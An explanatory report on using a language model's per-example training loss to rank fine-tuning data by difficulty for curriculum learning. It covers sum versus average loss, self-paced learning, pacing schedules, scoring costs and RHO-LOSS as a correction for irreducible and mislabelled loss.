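# Per-example training loss as a difficulty signal for curriculum learning, and its limits

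## Curriculum learning and two meanings of difficulty

Curriculum learning means training a machine-learning model on examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard, instead of the standard shuffled order. This requires a measure of how hard each example is. Developers of language models often sort examples by the model's own loss on each one, which is higher the worse the model predicts the desired answer. Loss is convenient, but it is less clear what it measures. Researchers who have ordered training data by loss or other scores report gains in some settings and none in others.

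### Token prediction and supervised fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "so long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a very low one (example from Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). To produce text, the model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

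The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network. Developers first set these by pretraining. The network predicts each successive token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. After pretraining alone, a model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a prompt asks. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and instead wrote an English sentence in which the small dog crossed the road.

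Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this problem. Developers continue training the model on pairs of a prompt and a reference response, the answer they want the model to reproduce. When the prompts are instructions, this is usually called instruction tuning. In one typical pair, the prompt asks for an English translation of the Spanish sentence "No tenía lavandería", and the reference response is "It didn't have a laundry facility." The model still learns by predicting one token after another, but only the response tokens count towards the loss, with the prompt serving as context.

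In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain that the word "supervised" is used because each prompt comes with a correct answer. They add that people write some of these answers by hand, simple templates turn older labelled datasets into others, and language models generate a growing share. One instruction dataset can therefore contain both one-word labels and long explanations. Many prompts also have several good answers, and a model that assigns more probability to one other than the reference response still incurs a loss.

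Fine-tuning usually involves a few passes over thousands of examples and takes a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining. At that scale, it is practical for a developer to score and sort the whole dataset before training begins.

### The easy-to-hard idea

Animal trainers have long taught complicated behaviour in small steps, which psychologists call shaping. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman argued from experiments with a small network that learning a grammar could depend on starting small. Rohde and Plaut challenged this conclusion in 1999. In *Curriculum Learning* (2009), Bengio, Louradour and colleagues named the idea in machine learning and formally defined it.

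In their definition, every example z has a weight W(z, λ) between 0 and 1, where λ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. If P(z) is the distribution of the full training data, then at stage λ the model trains on examples drawn in proportion to W(z, λ) · P(z). The sequence of distributions is a curriculum if no weight falls, the entropy of the distribution (a measure of how varied the examples are) keeps rising, and every weight reaches 1 by the end. In the simplest case, training starts on a small set of easy examples, and the set grows until it includes all the training data. Many later methods called curricula don't strictly meet this definition, because they make a single pass through a sorted dataset and leave the easy examples behind.

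Bengio and colleagues hoped for two benefits. Training might go faster, because the learner would waste less time on examples that were noisy or that it was not ready for. It might also find a better solution. A neural network's training problem has many local minima, parameter settings that no small change improves, and some are much better than others. Starting from a simplified version of the problem might steer the parameters towards a good minimum.

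Their experiments gave some support to both hopes. In one, a network learned to classify images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles, training first on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and then on the full variety of shapes. The best results came from spending half of the 256 permitted passes on the simple shapes. Because this network had seen more images than the baseline, the researchers also trained one on both sets mixed together from the start, and it did significantly worse than the curriculum. In another experiment, a small language model trained on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of the 5,000 most common words, which grew by 5,000 on each pass up to 20,000. The average logarithm of the rank the model gave to the correct next word, where lower is better, was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without, a statistically significant but small difference.

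In both cases the researchers decided by hand which examples were easy, choosing regular shapes in one and common words in the other. They gave no general definition of an easy example, and they said they set the pace arbitrarily.

Hacohen and Weinshall later separated these two decisions in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (2019). A scoring function assigns each example a number for its difficulty, and a pacing function determines how many of the lowest-scoring examples are available at each training step. More recent papers usually use the terms "difficulty score" and "schedule", and the schedule may also drop or reweight examples.

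### Complexity of the task and difficulty for the model

In one training example, the prompt is a request to total twenty prices, and the reference response includes every running total. The response is long and requires nineteen additions, but a model that has mastered addition predicts almost every token correctly. In another example, the prompt is a request for the maiden name of an obscure engraver's wife, and the reference response is a single surname. This requires no working out, but if the fact never appeared in the model's training data, the model can only guess.

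The sum has the higher intrinsic complexity, which is how demanding a task is when measured independently of any model, for example by the number of reasoning steps. The surname has the higher model-relative difficulty, which is how hard an example is for a particular model at a particular point in its training. Only model-relative difficulty changes with training. Once the model has learned the surname, that question becomes easy for it, while the sum still takes nineteen additions. A different model might have known the surname all along and made mistakes in the arithmetic.

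Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, makes nearly the same distinction between complexity, which is a fixed property of the example, and difficulty, which varies with the model's capability. Wu then treats complexity as one indicator of difficulty and groups both under a single heading, which is common and causes confusion. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, sort their scores into "problem-side" and "model-side" families. Their problem-side scores include the number of reasoning steps and the pass rate, which is the share of correct answers when the model they are about to train attempts a problem repeatedly. In the terms used here, the pass rate is a model-relative score.

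Both meanings of difficulty appear in "Curriculum Learning" (Bengio et al., 2009). Its experiments began with regular shapes and common words, which were simple regardless of which network was being trained. At the end of the paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed that a learner should concentrate on examples near the frontier of what it currently knows, neither too easy nor too hard. That frontier differs between learners and moves as each one learns.

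### From fixed scores to the model's own loss

The earliest scores for text difficulty use only features of the text, and they also take the least compute. Short sentences, common words and simple grammar count as easy. A developer can compute these scores once, without running a model, and they match most people's intuition about what makes reading hard.

*Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) found virtually no correlation between a text's length, word rarity or readability and any of its measures of how hard the text was for models to learn, including average loss. The study used one dataset, SNLI, in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It fine-tuned three older models and tracked how readily each learned about 3,600 of the sentence pairs. All the text features together explained less than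 a tenth of the variation in learning difficulty. SNLI sentences are short and the answers are single labels, so length may matter more where a response runs to a page of reasoning, but the result is a reason not to assume that it does.

A second complaint is that a length score ranks the data identically for weak and strong models, and throughout training. *Teaching According to Talents!* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this its main objection to earlier curricula for instruction tuning and introduces a training system called CAMPUS in response. Human ratings of difficulty are just as inflexible, and *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (Weinshall and colleagues, 2018) points out that they can also be unreliable or too expensive to collect. It uses another trained classifier to rank the examples instead. Hacohen and Weinshall also tried a variant that needs no outside model. They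 trained the network once in the ordinary way, ranked the data by the finished network's confidence, and started again from scratch, which requires a complete extra training run.

Scoring an example by the current model's own loss takes only one run of the model over a prompt and response already in the dataset, without generating any text. Nobody has to label examples as easy or hard. The score does require a reference response, which is a kind of label, but SFT data always includes one. The loss also changes as the model learns, so it can in principle follow the moving frontier that Bengio and colleagues described.

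If a developer computes the losses only once, before training, the ranking reflects the model as it was at the start and stays as fixed as a ranking by length. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues, 2026) calls a score "global" if it stays fixed throughout training and "local" if it depends on the model's current state; loss can be either. In the paper's survey of 107 curriculum strategies from 90 papers, the most common type of score uses both a model and the target task, as loss does. Researchers repeatedly give the rigidity of human rules as a reason for choosing this type.

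### Two questions, and the tests used to answer them

Whether per-example loss measures difficulty is a separate question from whether training in order of difficulty produces a better model. The answer to either can be yes while the answer to the other is no, but papers on curriculum learning often treat a good result as an answer to both.

A curriculum can help even when its measure of difficulty is poor. Other researchers have reported successful curricula based on text length and similar features, but Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage found these features almost unrelated to what was hard for models. They conclude that such gains must have another cause, for instance the way a schedule changes the mix of data at each stage. Hacohen and Weinshall identified one such side effect in image classification, where a schedule that begins with a small subset of the data acts like a higher learning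 rate, meaning larger adjustments to the parameters. They therefore also ran the schedule with random scores. It performed about as well as ordinary training, which is good evidence that the ranking itself produced the gain in their case.

*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments on Sudoku, programming and mathematics problems ranked by predefined difficulty levels rather than by the model's loss. With equal training budgets, going from easy to hard worked best on Sudoku, but no schedule was best on all three tasks.

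Even an accurate loss score does not determine whether training should favour easy or hard examples. Self-paced learning, a close relative of curriculum learning that dates from 2010, ranks examples by their difficulty for the current model and favours the easy ones. Hard-example mining uses the same kind of ranking but favours the hard ones. Hacohen and Weinshall note that both have shown benefits in experiments.

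Whether a model has become "better" is a matter of its score on problems kept out of the training data. A handful of tests recur in this literature:

- GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. One asks how much birdseed a man needs for three months at two half-cups a day.
- MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, graded in five levels of difficulty. MATH500 is a selection of 500 of its test problems.
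- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder contest of fifteen questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
- HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks in Python, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks.
- MT-Bench puts 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and a strong language model grades the replies.

The older of these tests are now too easy for the leading models, but curriculum experiments mostly use small open models, which still have room to improve. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned three models of four to eight billion parameters on shuffled data and measured 54 to 63 percent on GSM8K and 19 to 22 percent on MATH. They tested on 512 problems from each set, so a score near 60 percent has a standard error of about two percentage points. Many of the gains that researchers attribute to a curriculum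 are no larger than that. On a single AIME paper, one more correct answer raises the score by almost seven percentage points.

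## How the loss score is computed and turned into a training order

To score a training example, a developer joins the prompt and the reference response into a single sequence, feeds it to the model and records the probability the model assigns to each token of the response. The model predicts each token from the reference text before it, so a bad prediction early in the response does not affect later ones. The hardware can also process all the positions at once in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output).

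### From token probabilities to a score

Suppose the response has n tokens and the model gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. This is 0 for a token the model was certain of, 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 1.61 at 0.2 and 6.91 at 0.001. The developer then adds up the token losses or averages them:

- summed loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)
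- average loss = summed loss ÷ n
- perplexity = e^(average loss)

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability that the model would produce the whole response word for word, and the summed loss is the negative logarithm of that product. Perplexity makes the average loss easier to interpret. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens at each position.

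Perplexity ranks individual examples in the same order as average loss, but mean perplexity can rank groups of examples differently from mean loss. A pair of examples with average losses of 0 and 4 has a mean loss of 2 and a mean perplexity of about 28. A pair with average losses of 3 each has a higher mean loss but a lower mean perplexity, about 20. A system that compares whole batches can therefore reach different decisions depending on which measure it uses.

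These formulas leave out the prompt tokens, as SFT usually does. *How Far Can Camels Go* (2023), a study of open instruction datasets, does this with a mask that multiplies each token's loss by 1 if the token belongs to a response and by 0 otherwise. In a conversation with several turns, the loss includes all of the assistant's replies. The usual reason for excluding prompts is that the model should learn to answer questions, not to predict them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that loss on prompt tokens wastes part of the training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

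Leaving prompt tokens out of the loss may not be the best choice for training. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, fine-tuned 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens. Averaged over five benchmarks, the standard weighting was not the best for any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weighting beat it by 6.55 percent on average, but this somewhat overstates the gain because the same benchmarks were used to choose the best weighting and to measure its performance. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes counting the instruction tokens in full. The case for leaving the prompt out is stronger for a difficulty score, because a long, oddly worded question would otherwise raise the score even when the model can easily predict the answer.

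### Sum or average

The standard training loss pools the response tokens of many examples and divides by their total number. A difficulty score has to give each example a number of its own, and the choice between sum and average can reverse the ranking. Here are three invented responses:

| Response | Token probabilities | Summed loss | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 tokens at 0.2 | 6.44 | 1.61 | 5.00 |
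| B | 100 tokens at 0.9 | 10.54 | 0.105 | 1.11 |
| C | 99 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.001 | 7.90 | 0.079 | 1.08 |

Summing the token losses ranks B as harder than A, while averaging them reverses the order. The model predicts every token of B well, but B's hundred small losses add up to more than A's four large ones. The sum therefore partly measures length, and sorting by it tends to put short responses first.

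The average can also hide a hard token. In response C, the model assigns almost zero probability to one token, which might be the key step of a solution. Averaging combines that token's high loss with the low losses of 99 easy tokens, so C ranks as the easiest of the three.

Li and colleagues use the summed loss in CAMPUS, while Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, use perplexity, which corrects for length. Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, score a sentence by adding up the negative logarithms of its words' frequencies, which gives the summed loss of a language model that ignores context. They prefer the sum because it reflects both word rarity and sentence length, and they expect both to make translation harder.

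*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) compares raw and length-normalised versions of a related score on data that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. The paper suggests that normalising may be a mistake because it favours short responses that teach the model little. Selecting examples by length alone worked substantially worse than using the raw score, so the raw score reflects more than length. These results are evidence about which examples are useful for training, which are not necessarily the hard ones.

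Selecting examples by length alone can also work well. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the 5 percent of the Alpaca instruction dataset with the longest responses. The model averaged 57.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 47.4 after fine-tuning on the whole dataset and 58.7 with their own, much more elaborate selection method. A summed loss could produce a similar gain just by tracking length, so experiments that use summed loss need a comparison with length alone.

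### Reference responses and the model's own text

The perplexity formula works for any text, including text that the model has just written. Jia and colleagues calculate "sequence-level perplexity" without using the reference response. For each problem, they sample 20 answers from the model, compute the perplexity of each under the same model, and take the average.

A question can have a low perplexity on the model's own answer and a high perplexity on the reference response. Suppose the model answers the question about the maiden name of an obscure engraver's wife with a wrong one-token surname, to which it assigns a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of its own answer is 1.11, which suggests an easy question. If the correct surname is also one token and has a probability of 0.001, the reference response has a perplexity of 1,000. Perplexity on the model's own text measures the model's confidence,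 which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

Papers do not always make clear which loss they mean. In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train small "student" models on worked solutions from larger "teacher" models. Their main text describes the difficulty score as the loss of the student's "generated solution", but their appendix describes it as the student's per-sample loss, which would normally mean the loss on a response it was given. *EDCO* (2026), a fine-tuning method for specialised fields such as medicine and law, ranks examples by "inference entropy". This measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it can also be low when the model is wrong.

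A reference response can be written by a person or a model, as long as it is a fixed training target. Li, Zhan and colleagues had a different language model write theirs, but the perplexity they compute is still a loss on the reference response because the model in training has to reproduce those texts.

### One sort or repeated scoring

In the simplest procedure, the developer scores all the data with the initial model, sorts it once and keeps that order. Cao and colleagues sort from low to high loss. Li, Zhan and colleagues sort about 338,000 worked solutions from high to low perplexity and use the same order in every epoch (full pass over the data). They found that four epochs were usually enough. From the second epoch on, the ranking reflects an earlier state of the model.

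The alternative is to re-score the data as training goes on. *Fine-Grained Data Ordering Improves Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets a new order in each epoch. In their method, IterIT, Jia, Ren and colleagues re-score before each epoch and use the scores to select examples. They divide the perplexity of the reference response given the instruction by its perplexity without the instruction. A low ratio means the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. They call this ratio a complexity score, but it depends on the model, so in this report's terms it measures model-relative difficulty.

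Evidence is mixed on how much the ranking changes during training. In a preliminary analysis, Jia, Ren and colleagues compared the top 5 percent of examples before training and after one epoch, and found that about 55 percent of the later group had not been in the earlier one. Cao and colleagues argue that relative difficulty is largely stable. They trained on the easier half of their data, then re-scored the harder half with the updated student and sorted it again. They tested two student models on four benchmarks. Re-sorting raised accuracy in four of the eight combinations and lowered it in the other four, never by more than half a percentage point. Their results varied by at least that much between repeated runs.

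These findings are compatible. A small shift in scores can replace many members of the top 5 percent while leaving most examples in the same half of the ranking. The two teams also used different scores and data. Cao and colleagues ran a fairly weak test of re-scoring, since re-scoring could only rearrange examples within the harder half. They found that one re-sort made no detectable difference in their system, which does not show that the ranking stayed the same.

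### Self-paced learning

Self-paced learning builds re-scoring into the training objective. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, wanted to avoid asking people which examples are easy, because what is easy for a person may not be easy for the algorithm. They give every example i a switch vᵢ, which is 1 if the example takes part in training and 0 if it does not. If w stands for the model's parameters and fᵢ(w) for its loss on example i, the task is to choose w and all the switches so as to minimise

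r(w) + Σ vᵢ fᵢ(w) − (1/K) Σ vᵢ

Here r(w) is a standard penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, and K is a positive number that the developer sets. Without the last term, switching every example off would be the easiest way to reduce the losses. The last term prevents this by giving a reward of 1/K for each example that stays in.

The selection rule follows in two steps. Collecting the terms that contain vᵢ turns the objective into

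r(w) + Σ vᵢ (fᵢ(w) − 1/K)

With the parameters fixed, each switch affects only its own term, so it can be set independently of the others. The bracket is negative when the example's loss fᵢ(w) is below 1/K and positive when it is above, so the total is lowest when only the examples with losses below this threshold are switched on.

The algorithm selects the examples whose losses are below the threshold, trains on them, recomputes the losses and selects again. Kumar and colleagues started with a threshold that admitted more than half the data and divided K by 1.3 each round, which raises the threshold by 30 percent. If the threshold started at 0.5 and three examples had losses that stayed at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.4, the first would be included from the start, the second from round two and the third from round five, when the threshold reaches 1.43.

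In practice, the losses change during training. If training on easy examples improves the model's predictions on a harder one, that example enters early. It can drop out again if its loss rises. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues describe easiness as a property of sets of examples, not single ones. A set is easy if one choice of parameters fits all of it well. An example with a high irreducible loss, the part that learning cannot remove, enters only after the threshold passes that level.

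A sorted curriculum uses only the ranks of the losses, but self-paced learning compares their values to a threshold. If the loss is summed over tokens instead of averaged, a long response may stay above that threshold for many rounds even if the model predicts each token well.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on models much simpler than today's neural networks. They compared it with the standard algorithm 40 times on the task of grouping noun phrases in a document that refer to the same thing. The method reached a significantly better value of the training objective in 11 comparisons, and the standard algorithm did so in one. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* (2015) argues that the method is prone to overfitting (fitting the training data too closely to do well on new data) because it ignores prior knowledge about the examples.

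### Pacing

Once the examples are ranked, someone still has to decide how quickly training should move through them. Under strict sorting, the model trains on the examples one after another in order of score, so their order depends on even tiny differences in score, many of which may be noise. To reduce this sensitivity, Jia and colleagues also split the data into three tiers, shuffle the examples within each tier and train on the tiers in turn. Tiers require further settings, such as how long to spend on each. Platanios and colleagues point to earlier translation experiments with five tiers, in which the benefits depended heavily on such settings.

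An expanding window starts with the easiest examples and adds harder ones without dropping any. Bengio and colleagues defined a curriculum this way. In the best-known version, Platanios and colleagues convert each difficulty score to a percentile and define the "competence" c(t) as the share of the data available at training step t. If c(t) is 0.3, the algorithm draws its next batch at random from the easiest 30 percent.

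Their simplest competence function rises in a straight line from a starting share c₀ to 1 at step T, when the curriculum ends:

c(t) = min(1, c₀ + (1 − c₀) · t/T)

The drawback is that new examples keep arriving at the same rate while the window grows, so each newcomer has a smaller chance of appearing in a batch. To give the model more time with the later ones, Platanios and colleagues make the rate of arrival inversely proportional to the size of the window, dc/dt = P/c, where P is a constant. Multiplying both sides by c and integrating gives c² = 2Pt + c₀². Since c has to equal 1 at step T, 2P must be (1 − c₀²)/T, and the result is a square-root function:

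c(t) = min(1, √(c₀² + (1 − c₀²) · t/T))

Replacing the squares with p-th powers and the square root with a p-th root gives a whole family of curves. With c₀ = 0.01, the value that Platanios and colleagues used, the window grows as follows:

| Share of the curriculum completed | Linear (p = 1) | Square root (p = 2) | Fifth root (p = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% of the data | 32% | 63% |
| 25% | 26% | 50% | 76% |
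| 50% | 51% | 71% | 87% |

A higher p admits most of the data almost at once and leaves more time for the hardest examples. Platanios and colleagues got their best results with p = 2. As they raised p further, performance approached that of training without a curriculum.

An expanding window also changes how often each example appears. Over the curriculum phase, the easiest examples appear about 4.7 times as often as the average example with the linear function, and about twice as often as the average with the square-root function. With both functions, the hardest examples almost never appear until the phase is over. A difference from the shuffled baseline could therefore come from this repetition rather than from the order.

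Competence in these formulas depends only on the step number, c₀ and T, so at step 1,000 it is the same for a model that learns quickly and one that learns nothing. Platanios and colleagues chose T by first training without a curriculum and noting when the model reached about 90 percent of its final score, so the schedule draws on one earlier run but does not respond to the current one. They mention that competence could depend on the loss or on performance on held-out data, but they did not try this. *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) estimates competence from the model's results on a development set. It argues that a fixed curve may not suit translation with little training data, where models improve slowly at first.

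"Competence-aware" means something different when it describes a difficulty score. A competence-aware score depends on the model's current parameters, as loss does when a developer recomputes it during training. A schedule can combine such a score with a window that depends only on time, or combine a fixed score, such as sentence length, with a window that follows the model's progress.

### What scoring costs

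Scoring a dataset once takes one forward pass over every example. Training on an example also requires a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters and takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. One round of scoring therefore takes about a third as much computation as an epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. In a run of three epochs, scoring once adds about 11 percent to the computation, and scoring all the data before every epoch adds about 33 percent. *Difficulty Is Not Enough* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the overhead of its own curriculum method as negligible.

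Other scores that change with the model can take much more computation. In *Level Up*, Inamdar and Anderson (2026) criticise dynamic curricula for the considerable extra computation needed to obtain gradient information, which requires backward passes. Computing the loss doesn't require backward passes. It also takes less computation than the perplexity of the model's own answers, which requires generating 20 answers to each problem token by token. *EDCO* estimates a sequence's entropy from only its first tokens, which cuts the computation time by 83.5 percent.

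Re-scoring every example at every training step would take a full pass over the dataset per step. IterIT reduces this work by scoring all N examples once, keeping a shortlist and re-scoring only the shortlist before each later epoch. If it trains on M examples per epoch and the shortlist holds a · M examples, it computes N + a · M · (epochs − 1) scores in total. On the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, with M at 5 percent of the data, a = 3 and three epochs, this comes to 67,600 scores, compared with more than 12 million for re-scoring everything at each step. But an example that misses the first shortlist can never be added later, however much its score changes.

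Even 67,600 scores are a lot compared with the training, which here processes only 7,800 examples over the three epochs. Each score also takes two forward passes, one with the instruction and one without. Scoring takes little compute compared with training on the full dataset, but it can take more than training on a small selection.

A developer can also record losses during training, which adds almost no computation because each training step computes them anyway. However, these losses come from different states of the model. If the model improves during an epoch, an example seen early in the epoch will seem harder than an equally difficult one seen late.

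## Mathematical analysis of what current loss says about difficulty

A high loss on a training example may mean that the model still has something to learn from it, or that no model could have predicted the reference response. A short derivation separates the loss into these two parts and shows why a developer who sees only the loss cannot tell them apart.

### Irreducible and reducible loss

Suppose that the writers of a dataset answer a certain prompt with response y with probability p(y), and that the model gives the same response probability q(y). The model's summed loss on y is −ln q(y). Averaged over the responses the writers might give, this is

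expected loss = Σ p(y) · (−ln q(y))

Since −ln q(y) equals −ln p(y) + ln(p(y)/q(y)), the average splits into two sums:

expected loss = Σ p(y) · (−ln p(y)) + Σ p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y))

The sum containing only p is the entropy of the true distribution. Training changes q but not p, so this part is irreducible. The sum containing the ratio p/q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution. It is never negative and reaches zero only when q matches p, so this part is reducible.

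The split is standard in work on large models. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets the loss this way, on the idea that unlimited data, model size and compute would leave only the entropy. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, apply the same identity to single tokens.

Suppose a prompt asks for the name of any season, the writers choose each of the four equally often, and each name is one token. A model that has learned this distribution perfectly gives each season a probability of 0.25, so its loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.386 nats whichever season the reference response contains. Another prompt asks for a sum with one right answer, to which the same model gives a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.693 nats, all of it reducible. A developer who sorts by loss will treat the season prompt as harder, although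 the model has nothing left to learn from it.

The loss alone is not enough to detect the mistake, because the loss on the sum would also be 1.386 nats if the model gave the right total a probability of 0.25. Re-scoring doesn't help either. As the model masters the sum, its loss on that example falls towards zero, while its loss on the season prompt stays at 1.386. So as the model improves, ranking examples by current loss comes closer to ranking them by irreducible loss.

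Averaging the loss over tokens corrects this ranking in some cases. If the four good answers were each ten tokens long and differed from the first token on, a perfect model would have nonzero loss only on that token, and its average loss would be 0.139. The half-learned sum would then correctly rank as harder. But if the writer could have chosen among four equally good words at every position, the average would stay at 1.386 regardless of the response's length.

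Many prompts in instruction data have more than one good answer, and not all of them ask for opinions or stories. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, points out that programs with different variable names, formatting or algorithms can all meet the same specification. The entropy of the program's text is therefore above zero, even though a test suite can settle whether the program is correct. A competent programmer trying to predict someone else's correct solution would also have a loss far from zero.

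Whether the loss on an obscure fact, such as the maiden name of an engraver's wife, is reducible depends on what information the best possible predictor is allowed to use. There is one right answer, so a predictor with access to every parish register would have no loss. Majumdar defines the entropy relative to what the prompt contains and counts missing world knowledge as a source of it. A developer could remove that entropy by adding a retrieved document to the prompt.

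The model's own uncertainty does not separate the reducible part of the loss from the rest either. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that tokens it gives a 70 percent probability are correct 70 percent of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a fully calibrated model's average loss equals the average entropy of its own predictions. That entropy therefore includes the reducible part. In their example, a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated but has learned almost nothing.

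Researchers can estimate the irreducible loss of a whole corpus from how loss falls as models grow, but the estimate is imprecise. For recent web text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte. A corpus average also can't be used to tell whether a particular example is noisy.

### Wrong reference responses

Errors in the data make the problem worse. Suppose the model gives the right total of a sum a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong totals. If the dataset contains one of the wrong totals as the reference response, the loss is 2.89 nats, about four times the loss on the right one. If the model improves and gives the right total a probability of 0.99, its loss on the wrong reference response rises to 6.80 nats. So unless the model memorises the error, the example looks harder as the model gets better at arithmetic.

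A forward order puts such examples near the end of training, and a reverse order puts them near the start. A method that keeps selecting the highest losses returns to them repeatedly. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) measured this in image classification by randomly replacing the labels of 10 percent of the training images and recording which images each method selected. Selection by high loss picked far more of the corrupted images than random selection did.

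### Subtracting an estimate of the irreducible loss

The remedy that Mindermann and colleagues propose is to estimate the irreducible part with a second model and subtract it. They call the result the reducible holdout loss, or RHO-LOSS. For an example with prompt x and reference response y,

RHO-LOSS = L(y | x; current model) − L(y | x; holdout model)

where L is the loss and the holdout model has trained only on separate data from the same source.

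The formula comes from asking which example would most reduce the loss on the holdout data if the model trained on it now. Testing every candidate would take far too long, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Learning y would raise the probability of the holdout answers by the same factor as learning the holdout answers would raise the probability of y. Because loss is a negative log probability, the fall in holdout loss from training on y equals the fall in the loss on y from training on the holdout data, which can be computed without a trial run for each candidate.

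This equality is exact only for an ideal Bayesian learner whose second model is trained on the holdout data as well as everything the current model has been trained on so far. Mindermann and colleagues replace the Bayesian learner with ordinary training and use a holdout model that is smaller than the model being trained and stays fixed throughout the run. On a simple dataset of handwritten digits, they compared the resulting ranking with one from the closest approximation to the exact rule that they could compute. The rank correlation was 0.51, so the practical score only roughly approximates the derived one.

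It gives the following results for the season prompt, the sum and the surname. In this invented case, the holdout model has learned the seasons, assigns the correct total a probability of 0.9, and has seen no text about the engraver.

| Example | Current loss | Holdout loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four seasons, mastered | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Sum, right reference response | 0.693 | 0.105 | 0.588 |
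| Sum, wrong reference response | 2.890 | 4.500 | −1.610 |
| Surname no model has seen | 6.908 | 6.908 | 0 |

Current loss ranks the correctly labelled sum last of the four examples. RHO-LOSS ranks it first, and a perfect holdout model would raise its score to its full current loss of 0.693. The wrong total gets a negative score because the holdout model, which is better at arithmetic, assigns it an even lower probability than the current model does.

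The surname shows a limit of the method. The model could learn it from this one example, but nothing in the holdout data helps predict it, so the method scores it like noise. That is reasonable if the aim is to do well on other questions, but it is a poor rule for fine-tuning a model to teach it isolated facts.

In the experiments, the algorithm drew a large random batch, usually of 320 examples, and trained on the highest-scoring 10%. The table gives the final test accuracy for three ways of choosing the examples. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Clothing-1M has a million clothing pictures from the web, many of them mislabeled. In the two text tasks, the model judges a sentence's sentiment (SST-2) or grammar (CoLA).

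| Dataset | Highest loss | Random | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels randomised | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels randomised | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 65% | 70% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| CoLA | 78% | 76% | 80% |

Randomising a tenth of the labels ruined selection by high loss but barely affected RHO-LOSS. On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS reached 69 percent accuracy in 2 epochs, while random selection took 30 epochs. Averaged over several network designs, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection.

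Counting training steps overstates the savings, however, because the algorithm scores ten examples for each one it trains on. By the paper's formula, scoring takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training step itself, unless the developer finds a more efficient way to score. Mindermann and colleagues propose spreading the scoring over extra machines, which saves time but not computation. Even counting all computation, including training the holdout model, they used 2.7 times less than random selection to match its best accuracy on Clothing-1M.

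Training the second model that RHO-LOSS requires can be a modest burden, because the model need not be very accurate and can be reused. For Clothing-1M, a holdout model trained on a tenth of the data reached only 62 percent accuracy but was used for 40 training runs across five network designs. When there is no spare data, a developer can split the training set in two, train a small model on each half and use each model to score the other half. Still, RHO-LOSS is more complicated than scoring with the current model alone.

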